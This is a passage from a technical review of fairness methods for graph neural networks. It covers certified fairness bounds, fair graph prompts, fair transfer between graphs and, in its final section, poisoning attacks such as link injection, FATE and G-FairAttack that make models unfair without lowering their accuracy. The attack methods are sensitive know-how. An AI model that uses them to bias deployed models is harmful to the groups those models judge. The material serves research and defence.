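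The user can find R without testing any shifted copy. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a fixed ball that holds a share p of the outputs for h will hold at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \delta/\sigma)$ after a shift of length δ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When δ equals σ, a ball that holds slightly more than 84% of the outputs for h still holds at least 50% after the shift, so it is enough to sample around h and choose such a ball. The resulting bound on the adapter's movement is called $d_{cs}$.

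The classifier's part uses randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee. The smoothed classifier adds noise to its input many times and returns the most common answer. If the top class comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the answer cannot change within a radius of

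$$d_{rs} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With two classes, the worst-case classifier among those that return the top class with probability $p_A$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original input. If the shift is shorter than that, more than half of the noisy inputs stay on the original side of the boundary, so the majority answer does not change.

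In an invented example, the classifier's noise has σ = 1, and 90% of a borrower's noisy inputs come out as "will repay" and 10% as "won't". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, $d_{rs}$ is about 1.28. If a ball of radius 0.4 is large enough on the adapter's side, an exact centre would give $d_{cs}$ = 0.8, but finding it takes a lot of computation. Kumar and Goldstein use an approximate centre, for which the bound is three times the radius, or 1.2. That is below 1.28, so the borrower gets a certificate.

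With a radius of 0.5, the approximate bound would be 1.5, so the borrower would get no certificate. Using an exact centre would give a bound of 1.0, which would pass. A missing certificate therefore doesn't prove that the prediction depends on the group.

Both bounds are estimated from random samples, so each has a small probability of failing. If that probability is 1% for each, the certificate holds with at least 98% confidence for one person. Among 10,000 people, an average of up to 200 could have a faulty bound.

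### What the adapter changed

The table gives ΔSP in percentage points and the percentage of nodes with a certificate. The first column under each measure shows results for the same encoder without fairness training.

| Graph and encoder | ΔSP, none | ΔSP, RandAT | ΔSP, MinMax | Certified, none | Certified, RandAT | Certified, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, DGI | 7.87 | 5.93 | 3.81 | 27.63 | 37.05 | 89.59 |
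| Credit, EdgePred | 7.89 | 6.36 | 5.10 | 5.41 | 44.20 | 96.28 |
| Credit, GCA | 8.56 | 5.51 | 4.90 | 0.28 | 20.26 | 92.92 |
| Pokec_z, DGI | 4.69 | 1.90 | 1.64 | 1.47 | 10.99 | 94.51 |
| Pokec_z, EdgePred | 6.00 | 1.99 | 1.45 | 0 | 37.51 | 90.97 |
| Pokec_z, GCA | 7.68 | 4.23 | 2.33 | 13.9 | 16.14 | 95.75 |
| Pokec_n, DGI | 3.58 | 1.19 | 1.73 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 77.97 |
| Pokec_n, EdgePred | 2.48 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0 | 21.17 | 88.76 |
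| Pokec_n, GCA | 2.90 | 2.35 | 1.41 | 17.80 | 10.03 | 91.16 |
| Income, DGI | 23.07 | 15.43 | 8.75 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 81.01 |
| Income, EdgePred | 29.73 | 23.51 | 11.68 | 0.01 | 7.64 | 80.62 |
| Income, GCA | 21.52 | 16.72 | 9.92 | 0.45 | 5.84 | 90.68 |

Both schemes lowered ΔSP and ΔEO for every encoder on every graph. With MinMax and DGI, for instance, ΔEO fell from 6.51 to 2.60 on Credit and from 30.26 to 7.90 on Income. With only five runs per figure, some of the drops are within the noise. The fall from 3.58 to 1.73 on Pokec_n is about 1.3 standard errors, while the fall from 23.07 to 8.75 on Income is more than five. Still, improvement in all 48 comparisons is good evidence that the adapter works on these graphs, although the remaining gap of about nine points on Income is large.

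FairGNN, which trains a whole network, did about as well on Pokec, with a ΔSP of 1.91 on Pokec_z and 1.41 on Pokec_n. Its ΔSP was 9.20 on Credit and 15.39 on Income, much worse than the DGI version of MinMax. GraphPAR's advantages over FairGNN on the Pokec graphs are therefore mostly its lower computation and its certificate.

MinMax reduced accuracy in seven of the twelve combinations, including all three on Credit, but never by more than 1.54 points. The certificate applies only to the smoothed adapter and classifier, and smoothing can lower accuracy further. On Credit, GCA was 75.28% accurate without fairness training and 73.74% with the MinMax adapter. The smoothed MinMax model was 70.10% accurate, about five points below GCA without fairness training or smoothing. Smoothing alone accounts for much of this drop, since smoothed GCA without fairness training was 72.86% accurate. On Pokec_n,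 the smoothed models had nearly the same accuracy with MinMax as without fairness training.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and certified shares for the smoothed models, but not their ΔSP or ΔEO. A bank that deployed the certified version would have to measure those gaps again.

The certified shares for RandAT and MinMax may not be directly comparable on Credit, where the published commands train RandAT with ε = 0.7 and MinMax with ε = 0.5. If ε also sets the range that a certificate must cover, RandAT faced a harder test. On both Pokec graphs, ε is 0.5 for both schemes, and MinMax still has a far larger certified share. This is expected, because MinMax trains the adapter to reduce almost the same distance that $d_{cs}$ bounds.

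### What a certified node is protected against

The certificate covers movement along one line in vector space, not what would happen if the same person belonged to the other group. A borrower who was 20 years younger might have a different income, different spending habits and therefore different links in the Credit graph, so the encoder's vector could move in many directions besides α. Even along α, a limit of 0.5 goes only halfway between the group averages. Two people whose vectors differ by exactly α are guaranteed the same answer only if both have certificates, because each certificate extends only to the midpoint between them.

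The original image method has the same weakness in a milder form. Peychev and colleagues, who mostly used ε = 1, warn that their certificates may not always carry over to the real world, because people who look similar to a human observer may still fall outside the certified set. But their generator is invertible, so they could turn each shifted vector back into a picture and check that it looked like the same face with paler skin. GraphPAR has no decoder, so nobody can inspect the person whom h + 0.5α is meant to describe.

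α also contains whatever else differs between the groups on average. If younger borrowers default more often, part of α will carry information about default. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shifts leave task information intact because GraphPAR computes them without task labels, but that doesn't follow when the attribute and the label are correlated. Such a correlation may be why accuracy fell with all three encoders on Credit, though the experiments do not isolate the cause.

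A model can have a certificate for every person and still treat the groups very differently. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the second is 10 for everyone in group A. In group B, it is 0 for 80% of people and 50 for the rest. Both groups average 10 on the second number, so α points entirely along the first. If the adapter discards the first number and the classifier accepts anyone whose second number is above 5, no shift along α changes any decision, and each person is far enough from the threshold to be certified. The model accepts all of group A and 20% of group B, so ΔSP is 0.8. ΔEO could be just as large, depending on who would repay.

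On Pokec_n with DGI, RandAT and MinMax had similar ΔSP (1.19 and 1.73, a difference within the noise), but RandAT earned certificates for only 0.52% of nodes, compared with 77.97% for MinMax. An auditor who needs a limit on group gaps cannot get one from the certified share.

A classifier that always gives the same answer would also be certified fair for everyone, because no movement of the adapter's output could change its answer. Its $p_A$ is 1, and Cohen and colleagues' radius grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1. Certified shares therefore need an accuracy figure beside them, as the fairness gaps do, and even accuracy can mislead when one label is common. In one of Peychev and colleagues' tests, models predicted whether a celebrity was wearing earrings. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 78.21% of the test pictures, with a certified share of 100%. Their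 trained models were 82.3% to 85.0% accurate, about 4 to 7 percentage points better.

GraphPAR also needs group labels for some people to compute α. It doesn't need them at prediction time, and a modest sample might be enough because α is a difference between two averages, but some developers may not have even that. *fairGNN-WOD*, which proposes a method for incomplete demographic data, notes that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires creditors to ensure fairness without asking applicants for their race, religion, nationality or sex. Such a lender would have to estimate α from guessed group labels, and errors in the guesses would carry over into the direction that the certificate covers.

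Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method can handle several attributes at once by shifting along several directions, but they test only one at a time. Covering more attributes may reduce the share of cases that can be certified. In the image experiments by Peychev and colleagues, which predicted whether a person was smiling, 98.0% of pictures were certified against changes in skin tone alone, and 86.5% against joint changes in skin tone, apparent age and hair colour.

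### Later work and outside tests

Independent tests of GraphPAR are hard to find, and later comparisons tend to omit it. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) covers four methods that change how a network trains and three that change its data, but no adapters for pre-trained encoders. ADPrompt, from *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (Yang, Fu and Li, 2025), is a closer rival. It also keeps the encoder frozen and is tested on Credit and both Pokec graphs, but GraphPAR isn't among its seven baselines.

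Some newer theory addresses group gaps directly. Yang and colleagues bound the difference between the two groups' average output vectors in terms of how much each layer amplifies bias. *Fairness Aware Graph Representation Learning* (2025) presents FairGLite, a framework for settings with limited demographic data, and proves upper bounds on group fairness metrics. Such a bound is closer to what a regulator would ask for than a certificate for each node, if it is tight enough to rule out gaps of the size measured on Credit and Income.

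## Fair graph prompts and fair transfer between graphs

GraphPAR corrects vectors after the encoder has produced them. A graph prompt can act earlier, on the features and messages used to compute those vectors. The encoder's weights stay fixed, but the user can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. The user can then adjust the prompt to make predictions more accurate or less dependent on the group.

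The simplest prompt, one trainable vector added to everyone's features, is poorly suited to reducing differences between groups. If a feature averages 4 in group A and 2 in group B, adding 3 for everyone gives 7 and 5, and the difference is still 2. Such a prompt can affect the gap only indirectly, through the encoder's nonlinear steps or by moving people across the classifier's threshold. Multiplying the feature by 0.1 instead would reduce the difference to 0.2. A prompt meant for fairness should therefore treat some features, or some people, differently from others.

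FPrompt, from *Fairness-aware Prompt Tuning for Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), combines two prompts. According to *Adaptive Dual Prompting* (Yang, Fu and Li, 2025), a version of the ADPrompt paper, one prompt is fixed and represents the sensitive groups, and the other is trainable and fits the encoder to the task. Together they generate counterfactual data, which represent the same people as members of the other group, and guide how each node combines information from its neighbours. The counterfactuals resemble GraphPAR's shifted copies and probably share their weakness as stand-ins for real people. Guiding how nodes combine information matters because a person's friends may nearly all belong to one group, and changing the person's own features doesn't alter that.

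### How ADPrompt works

Yang and colleagues object that FPrompt modifies the graph's structure, which may destroy useful links. ADPrompt keeps every edge and intervenes in two places. The first is a gate on each person's features:

$$m_i = \sigma\big(\text{ReLU}(x_i U_1)\,U_2\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = m_i \odot x_i$$

Here $x_i$ holds person i's features, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two rows entry by entry. If the gate for a feature is 0.1, a value of 5 enters the encoder as 0.5. One small network, with weights $U_1$ and $U_2$, computes the gates for everyone. Training a separate gate for each person would fail, because most people have no task label and many are too far in the graph from anyone who has one.

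The second intervention is a correction to each message inside the encoder. When neighbour j sends its vector $h_j$ to person i, ADPrompt adds

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big([h_i \,\|\, h_j]\,W_1\big)\,W_2$$

where ‖ joins the two vectors end to end, and each layer has its own trainable $W_1$ and $W_2$. In the earlier four-person example, Ana has the number 1 and her friends Ben and Cem have 4 and 7, so her average is 4. A correction of −7 cancels Cem's message. Yang and colleagues treat this as equivalent to removing the edge, but in an averaging layer the cancelled message still counts as a zero. Ana would get 5/3, or about 1.67, whereas without the edge she would get 2.5.

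*Edge Prompt Tuning for Graph Neural Networks* points out that earlier graph prompts mostly ignored edges. However, correcting messages requires access to every layer of the encoder, while GraphPAR needs only the output vectors.

To make the prompts fair, ADPrompt trains them against an adversary, a linear classifier ω that tries to guess each person's sensitive attribute from the final vector. The full objective is

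$$\min_{\psi,\varphi,\pi}\ \max_{\omega}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{Sup}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}$$

where ψ is the gate network, φ the correction network and π the task classifier. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sup}}$ is the error on the task labels and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}$ is the adversary's error. The adversary minimises its own error. The prompts try to increase that error while keeping the task error low, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

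Once the two groups have the same average vector, a linear adversary can do no better than guess from the groups' sizes, however much the groups differ in other ways. In the earlier GraphPAR example, the number that decided the outcome had the same average in both groups, so a linear adversary could not have used it to tell them apart, even though the model accepted all of group A and only a fifth of group B.

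ADPrompt also requires the user to know the sensitive attribute of every node in the graph, because its adversarial loss averages over all nodes, even though it needs only a few task labels.

### What the fairness bound assumes

Yang and colleagues support the design with a bound on the group gap, which they track layer by layer. Let $\Delta^{(l)}$ be the distance between the two groups' average vectors after layer l. They write

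$$\Delta^{(l)} \le \gamma^{(l)}\,\Delta^{(l-1)} + \epsilon^{(l)}$$

where γ describes how much the layer amplifies an existing gap and ε is the gap that the graph's structure adds. With two layers this becomes

$$\Delta^{(2)} \le \gamma^{(2)}\gamma^{(1)}\Delta^{(0)} + \gamma^{(2)}\epsilon^{(1)} + \epsilon^{(2)}$$

Suppose the initial gap is 1, γ is 1.5 and ε is 0.2 in both layers. The bound is 1.7 after one layer and 2.75 after two. If the gate cut the initial gap to 0.6, and the corrections cut γ to 1.2 and ε to 0.1, the final bound would be about 1.08.

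The proof assumes all three of those reductions on the grounds that adversarial training produces them, but the design doesn't guarantee this. A gate can even widen the gap. Suppose the first feature is 1 for everyone, and the second is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. A gate that reads the second feature could multiply the first by 1 for group A and by 0.2 for group B, creating a difference of 0.8 where there was none. Training should discourage this, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

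The bound also applies only to the distance between group averages. Averaging over neighbours can make groups easier to tell apart even while that distance shrinks, as the earlier signal-to-noise calculation showed.

### What the ADPrompt experiment supports

The experiment used Credit, both Pokec graphs, and German (a graph of 1,000 bank customers with gender as the sensitive attribute). Yang and colleagues pre-trained encoders in four ways: InfoMax (another name for DGI), GraphCL, GAE (which reconstructs edges) and BGRL (which aligns two altered views of a graph). The paper doesn't define its main setting, "50-shot", which normally means 50 labelled examples per class, or 100 in total for a yes-or-no task. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and the paper doesn't report standard deviations.

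The table shows six of the sixteen combinations, with accuracy in per cent and ΔEO in percentage points. "Plain" is a classifier trained on the frozen encoder without a prompt.

| Pre-training and graph | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, FPrompt | Accuracy, ADPrompt | ΔEO, plain | ΔEO, FPrompt | ΔEO, ADPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax, Credit | 54.19 | 55.99 | 58.14 | 3.80 | 1.69 | 1.08 |
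| GraphCL, Credit | 59.10 | 54.83 | 59.86 | 4.38 | 4.10 | 0.91 |
| GraphCL, German | 64.50 | 58.67 | 65.50 | 4.52 | 3.47 | 2.14 |
| GraphCL, Pokec_n | 70.42 | 72.55 | 76.05 | 2.10 | 0.54 | 1.27 |
| GAE, Pokec_n | 70.63 | 71.93 | 73.62 | 2.40 | 4.89 | 1.90 |
| BGRL, Pokec_z | 70.34 | 65.07 | 66.12 | 6.30 | 1.43 | 0.99 |

ADPrompt had a smaller ΔSP and a smaller ΔEO than the plain classifier in all sixteen combinations, and it was more accurate in thirteen. That consistency is the best evidence for the method. The evidence for FPrompt is less convincing, because it had smaller gaps than the plain classifier in 24 of 32 comparisons, while GPF, which adds one shared vector and has no fairness objective, did so in 20.

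Individual figures are much less reliable. With three runs per method, a difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. In the GraphPAR experiments, the standard deviation of ΔEO for uncorrected encoders on Pokec_n was at least 1.05 points. If it was that low here, a difference would have to be about 2.4 points to be significant, and FPrompt's lead over ADPrompt with GraphCL on Pokec_n (0.54 against 1.27) is much smaller than that. The drop from 3.80 to 1.08 with InfoMax on Credit would be significant only if the standard deviation was below about 1.2.

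Three runs are especially few for training ADPrompt, whose gate masks sensitive features adversarially. Chen, Wu and colleagues report in *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* that adversarial methods using such masks are unstable, partly because the masks are uncertain.

The 3.80 may also be a misprint. In Yang and colleagues' 10-shot results, the same classifier has a ΔEO of 1.80, and the classifier's other 47 figures are identical in the 10-shot and 50-shot tables. Training on five times as many labels would not give the same results to two decimal places, so the plain classifier apparently had the same training in both comparisons. In at least one of them, it was therefore trained on a different number of labels from ADPrompt. If 1.80 is correct, ADPrompt's improvement in that row is 0.72 points, not 2.72.

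The test set for German has 200 people, which is too few to rank the methods. Even if they split evenly by gender, a perfectly fair model that approved 70% of them would show an average ΔSP of about five points by chance. ADPrompt's four averages on German are between 1.3 and 2.6.

Low accuracy is a more basic problem. In the original German data, 700 of the 1,000 customers are good risks, and in the data behind Credit, about 78% of customers did not default. If the test sets have similar proportions, predicting the more common class for everyone would be more accurate than ADPrompt in all eight combinations on these two graphs, and both gaps would be zero. Training on equal numbers from each class may explain some of the shortfall, because it leads a model to predict the rarer class more often.

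For the same reason, ADPrompt's small gaps on Credit don't show that it is better than GraphPAR. With the same pre-training method, the uncorrected classifier had a ΔSP of 2.03 at 54% accuracy in the ADPrompt experiments, compared with 7.87 at about 75% accuracy in the GraphPAR experiments. A classifier that has learned little about the task may also have little basis for treating groups differently.

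It is also unclear which part of ADPrompt produces the benefit. The gates were lowest on the sensitive columns, such as age and gender, so some of the benefit might come from simply blanking those columns. None of the seven baselines tests this. One baseline uses adversarial learning without prompts, but the appendix describes it as training against changes to the graph or features, which defends against attacks rather than hiding group membership. Yang and colleagues did remove the gate and the corrections in a separate test with InfoMax, and found that both helped.

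### Moving to a graph without group labels

A user who adapts a model to a new graph may have no task labels there and no record of anyone's group. Fairness on the old graph is then weak reassurance. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the shares of true positives in the two groups that a model correctly predicts, on a source graph S and a target graph T. It follows that

$$\Delta EO_T \le \Delta EO_S + |r_0^T - r_0^S| + |r_1^T - r_1^S|$$

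If the model correctly identifies 80% of the positives in both groups on the source graph, ΔEO is 0. If that rate stays at 80% for one group on the target graph but falls to 65% for the other, ΔEO rises to 0.15.

*Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tries to keep the last two terms small. It generates altered versions of the training graph, then trains the encoder to give similar vectors to people who share both a group and a label across the versions. *DANCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also creates artificial data, giving more weight to smaller groups and difficult cases. Both methods prepare a model for a graph it has not seen, so their value depends on how closely the artificial graphs resemble the real target.

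*CELL*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the target graph directly. Its source graph has task labels and sensitive attributes, but its target graph has neither. Methods such as *Sparse Causal Discovery with Generative Intervention for Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* already transfer from a labelled graph to an unlabelled one, but they are not designed for fairness.

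CELL assumes a causal model of how the graph was generated. It trains one encoder to capture the sensitive attribute and another to capture the factors that cause the outcome. To keep the two encoders' output vectors separate, it minimises the conditional mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one vector helps predict the other among people who share the same value of a third variable.

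If the condition only has to hold among nodes with the same true label, it allows for real differences between groups. When two groups repay loans at different rates, any vector that predicts repayment well will reveal something about group membership, but it need not do so among people who repay. This separation therefore suits ΔEO better than ΔSP.

CELL estimates the target graph's task labels and sensitive attributes, and uses similarities between nodes to reduce bias in their vectors. It also builds a bipartite graph, which helps align source and target without transferring biased relationships. The abstract reports better predictions and fairness than strong baselines on real and synthetic data, but doesn't give the size of the gains.

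Much depends on how accurate the guessed attributes are. Suppose the two groups are equally large and each guess is right 80% of the time, regardless of what the model predicts for that person. A true ΔSP of 10 points would then be measured as 6. With errors like these, closing the measured gap would also close the real one. But errors are unlikely to be random. A method that relies on similar nodes or neighbours could easily place a minority member with mostly majority friends in the majority, and its fairness training would then misdirect its corrections for that person.

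Researchers have tried two ways around this on single graphs where only some people disclose their group. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGLite, which infers the missing attributes and enforces fairness mainly where the inference is confident. The paper cites evidence that fewer than 30% of users volunteer demographic information, and notes that members of disadvantaged groups may withhold it for fear of discrimination. People whose group is hard to infer would get the least protection from FairGLite. *Fair Graph Machine Learning Under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2026) instead fills in the missing attributes with values close to the worst case for fairness, and trains the classifier to limit bias under those values. In the paper's experiments, this often balanced fairness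 and accuracy better than the alternatives when the gaps in the data were adversarial.

FairGLite's proven upper bound on ΔSP is unlikely to help an auditor. The bound is the difference between the predictions at the two group centres plus a term for how widely each group's vectors spread around its centre. This second term has to cover the variation in predictions within each group. If a confident model approves half of each group, that term alone reaches 100 percentage points, the largest possible ΔSP.

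CELL's setting resembles the use of a graph foundation model more closely than the ADPrompt experiment does, because the user moves to a different graph and may not know anyone's group there. But CELL needs a labelled source graph during adaptation, and someone who downloads a foundation model often gets only the weights. That user would still need real group labels for some people on the new graph to check the result. If the model approves about half of each group, measuring ΔSP with a standard error of two percentage points requires roughly 1,250 people per group.

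## Attacks that aim to make a graph model unfair

Changes to a graph that make a model less fair can be accidental or deliberate. An attacker tries to make the model favour one group while keeping its overall accuracy about the same, so that a developer who checks only accuracy sees nothing wrong. The attacker might want better loan or salary predictions for their own group, or to make a competitor's or a government agency's model look biased.

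### False links between groups

The simplest attack adds false links. Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, divide people into four sets by true label and group, then link random members of two chosen sets. Their analysis starts by writing the gap between groups A and B in terms of the model's errors:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{FP_A - FN_A}{n_A} - \frac{FP_B - FN_B}{n_B} + (\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

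FP is the number of people the model wrongly accepts, FN is the number it wrongly rejects, n is the size of a group, and π is the share of the group whose true label is positive. The gap is signed, so a positive value means the model favours group A. If most links in the graph join people with the same label, a false link between two people with different labels should cause errors for both of them, and a false link between two people with the same label should prevent errors.

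| False link | Expected effect on errors | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in B to negative in A | More wrong rejections in B, more wrong acceptances in A | Moves towards A |
| Positive in B to negative in B | More of both errors in B | Unclear, because the two offset each other |
| Positive in B to positive in A | Fewer wrong rejections in both groups | Unclear, for the same reason |
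| Positive in B to positive in B | Fewer wrong rejections in B | Moves towards B |

An invented example shows how the first kind of link works. Suppose a model averages each person's score with their friends' scores and accepts anyone whose average is above 5. Eva, in group B, has a score of 8 and one friend with 4, so her average is 6 and the model accepts her. Finn, in group A, has a score of 2 and one friend with 6, so his average is 4 and the model rejects him. Both decisions are right. After an attacker links the two, Eva's average is (8 + 4 + 2) / 3, or about 4.7, and Finn's is (2 + 6 + 8) / 3, or about 5.3, so the model wrongly rejects Eva and accepts Finn.

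If each group has ten people and the model correctly accepts five in each, two such links make it accept seven in group A and three in group B. ΔSP rises from 0 to 0.4, and accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Most developers would notice that fall, but real models make many errors even before an attack. If two of the four changed predictions had been wrong beforehand, the attack would have corrected them and accuracy would have stayed the same. People near the threshold are the easiest to push across it, and they are also the people a model most often gets wrong.

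The attack is even harder to notice when the target group is small. If group B is a tenth of the population, wrongly rejecting another 40% of its members lowers overall accuracy by only four percentage points.

Hussain and colleagues first tested the four kinds of link on artificial graphs of 4,000 people, in which the features carried no information about the group. Links from positives in one group to negatives in the other still created a gap between the groups, so false links alone were enough to make the model unfair. As they added more links, the effect peaked and then shrank. They suggest this happens because the attacked people end up with such unusual neighbours that the network learns to recognise them.

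They then attacked the two Pokec networks and a network of computer scientists from the DBLP bibliography, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The attacker knows everyone's links, features and gender, and some people's true labels, but not the victim model's weights. The attacker uses a stand-in model to predict the missing labels, then adds false links before the victim model is trained. The limit on added links ranges from 5% to 30% of the number of existing links.

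On Pokec_z, adding 10% more edges widened the gap to about 20 percentage points. The attacker needed to add 20% to create a gap of that size in the other group's favour, because the false links first had to cancel the existing bias. Accuracy barely changed on any of the three networks. By contrast, PR-BCD, an attack designed to reduce accuracy, did so sharply but had little effect on the gap. Testing a model against one kind of attack is therefore a poor way to judge how well it resists the other.

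The attack was tested on three ordinary networks (a GCN, a graph attention network and GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours) and two trained to be fair, FairGNN and NIFTY. It increased the gap for both of the fair ones. With a budget of 15%, it still did considerable harm when the attacker knew only a tenth of the labels.

The 10% budget is larger than it sounds. Pokec_z has 617,765 edges, so the attacker adds about 62,000 links, most of them between other people's accounts. Each of the roughly 10,500 members of the smaller of the two linked sets would get about six false friends, while the average user has 18 friends.

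The result also implies that encouraging links between groups, a common remedy for unfair predictions, can widen the gap even without an attacker. This can happen if the new links mostly join successful members of one group to unsuccessful members of the other. The remedy is used because links between groups make group membership harder to infer from a person's friends, as in the earlier homophily calculation.

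### Choosing the edges by optimisation

Random links within a chosen pair of sets waste much of the budget, because many of them change nobody's prediction. To choose better, the attacker has to predict how the victim will respond to each change. That makes poisoning a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal{B}(\theta^*, A') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta, A')$$

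On the outer level, the attacker changes at most Δ edges to produce the altered graph A′ that maximises the trained model's bias $\mathcal{B}$. On the inner level, the victim trains on A′, choosing the weights θ that minimise its training loss. In an evasion attack, the victim has already trained on the clean graph, so the trained weights θ* are fixed and only the outer level remains to be solved.

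An exact solution is out of reach. A graph of 1,000 people has 499,500 possible edges, and each combination of changes would need its own training run. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) introduced an approximation, known as Metattack, for attacks on accuracy. It treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous number and writes training out as a chain of steps:

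$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t, A)$$

Here η is the size of each step. Every step depends on A, so the attacker can differentiate the final result back through all the steps. This gives the meta-gradient, an estimate of how a slight change in each edge would affect the model after training. The attacker flips the edge whose estimated effect most helps the attack, recomputes the meta-gradient, and repeats until the budget runs out.

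*Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents FATE, a poisoning attack that uses meta-gradients to target fairness. The attacker can choose the fairness measure, the type of victim model and the kind of change to the graph. The paper tests FATE against both statistical parity and individual fairness, on models trained with labels for only some of the nodes. A defender who monitors only statistical parity (ΔSP) could therefore miss an attack that makes the model treat similar people differently. The appendix also tests FATE on two fairness-aware models, FairGNN and, for individual fairness, InFoRM-GNN.

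Meta-gradients can be misleading because they measure the effect of a small change in an edge's strength, while a real edge is either present or absent. Suppose giving an edge a strength a between 0 and 1 raises the bias by a − a². The slope at zero is 1, so the edge looks like a good choice, but adding it fully leaves the bias unchanged. An edge with a constant slope of 0.3 would be better, because adding it raises the bias by 0.3. The survey *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes a later attack, AtkSE, that tries to reduce the instability such errors cause.

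### G-FairAttack and its limit on lost accuracy

*Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents G-FairAttack, which does not use gradients over edges. It flips each candidate edge in a stand-in model, measures how the bias changes, and keeps the best flip. For poisoning, it then retrains the stand-in before looking for the next edge. To save time, it examines only edges near people whose predictions look easy to change.

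The attacker sees the data but not the victim's architecture or weights, and does not know which fairness penalty the victim uses, if any. The stand-in is a simplified two-layer GCN that minimises its prediction error plus a penalty on the total variation between the two groups' scores:

$$TV = \int_0^1 |p_A(z) - p_B(z)|\,dz$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the densities of predicted scores in each group. ΔSP can never exceed this quantity. Nor can the Wasserstein distance, another common penalty, and under an extra condition the same holds for mutual information. A stand-in with a small TV therefore scores well on all three, which makes it a plausible substitute for a victim trained on any of them.

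G-FairAttack also limits how much the stand-in model's prediction loss on the training nodes can change, and it penalizes any flip that raises or lowers it. On a Facebook friendship graph, the loss changed by less than 0.5%.

The poisoning experiments allowed changes to 5% of edges on Facebook and on a small part of Pokec_z, and to 1% on Credit, or about 2,000 to 2,700 edges per dataset. The attacks targeted an ordinary GCN, FairGNN, a GCN with a penalty on ΔSP, and EDITS, which rewires the graph and adjusts its features to reduce bias before training. The table gives ΔSP in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The Metattack column shows a version that Zhang and colleagues adapted to target ΔSP, which resembles FATE in design. This adapted version ran out of memory on Credit.

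| Victim and graph | Clean | Link injection | Adapted Metattack | G-FairAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Facebook | 6.33 | 5.84 | 33.33 | 14.99 |
| GCN, Pokec_z | 8.39 | 2.46 | 44.90 | 6.15 |
| GCN, Credit | 10.61 | 18.58 | – | 10.87 |
| ΔSP penalty, Facebook | 4.63 | 1.42 | 9.45 | 15.65 |
| ΔSP penalty, Pokec_z | 1.55 | 0.76 | 4.88 | 7.76 |
| ΔSP penalty, Credit | 1.48 | 0.79 | – | 2.32 |
| FairGNN, Facebook | 2.71 | 0.33 | 3.86 | 10.64 |
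| FairGNN, Pokec_z | 0.80 | 1.24 | 6.08 | 3.91 |
| FairGNN, Credit | 4.78 | 4.89 | – | 5.85 |
| EDITS, Facebook | 1.36 | 3.04 | 4.50 | 6.15 |
| EDITS, Pokec_z | 3.32 | 2.47 | 2.83 | 4.85 |
| EDITS, Credit | 7.23 | 7.30 | – | 8.14 |

G-FairAttack widened the gap in eleven of the twelve rows and never lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 2.5 points. The results were strongest on Facebook, where all three fairness-aware victims had gaps several times larger after the attack. On Credit, where the budget was smaller, no increase exceeded about one point, and the increases for the GCN and FairGNN were well within the noise.

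Against the ordinary GCN, the adapted Metattack did far more damage than G-FairAttack. Zhang and colleagues explain that G-FairAttack's stand-in model trains with a fairness penalty that the GCN lacks, so it models the GCN poorly. Having a stand-in that resembles the target evidently matters more than having accurate gradients. The total variation penalty may add little. In a separate test on Credit, G-FairAttack raised FairGNN's gap from 6.70 to 8.06, and a version with no fairness penalty raised it to 7.87. The standard deviations were above one point, so the difference between the two versions is within the noise.

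The table probably understates the threat from link injection, which narrowed the gap in seven rows. Hussain and colleagues found that false links that work against a model's existing bias must first cancel it, and a 5% budget might only be enough to do that. An attacker who first checked which group the model favours could add links that increase the bias instead.

Stable accuracy is also less impressive on these graphs than it sounds. On Pokec_z, the adapted Metattack raised the GCN's gap by more than 36 points and lowered its accuracy by only 1.4, from 61.5% to 60.1%. If the two groups were equal in size and every changed prediction had been right before, a change that large would lower accuracy by about 18 points. The attack must therefore have corrected nearly as many errors as it caused, which is possible only with a weak model. On Facebook, some attacked models had 78.66% accuracy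 and gaps of exactly zero on both measures in every run, the same pattern as a model that gives everyone the same answer. The unattacked GCN's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 80.25%.

GraphSAGE, which was about 92% accurate on Facebook, was much harder to make more unfair. Its gap was already 16.8 points, and G-FairAttack raised it only to 18.9. Higher accuracy may leave fewer borderline people whose predictions the attacker can change, but GraphSAGE also handles a person's own features separately from their neighbours', which could protect it too.

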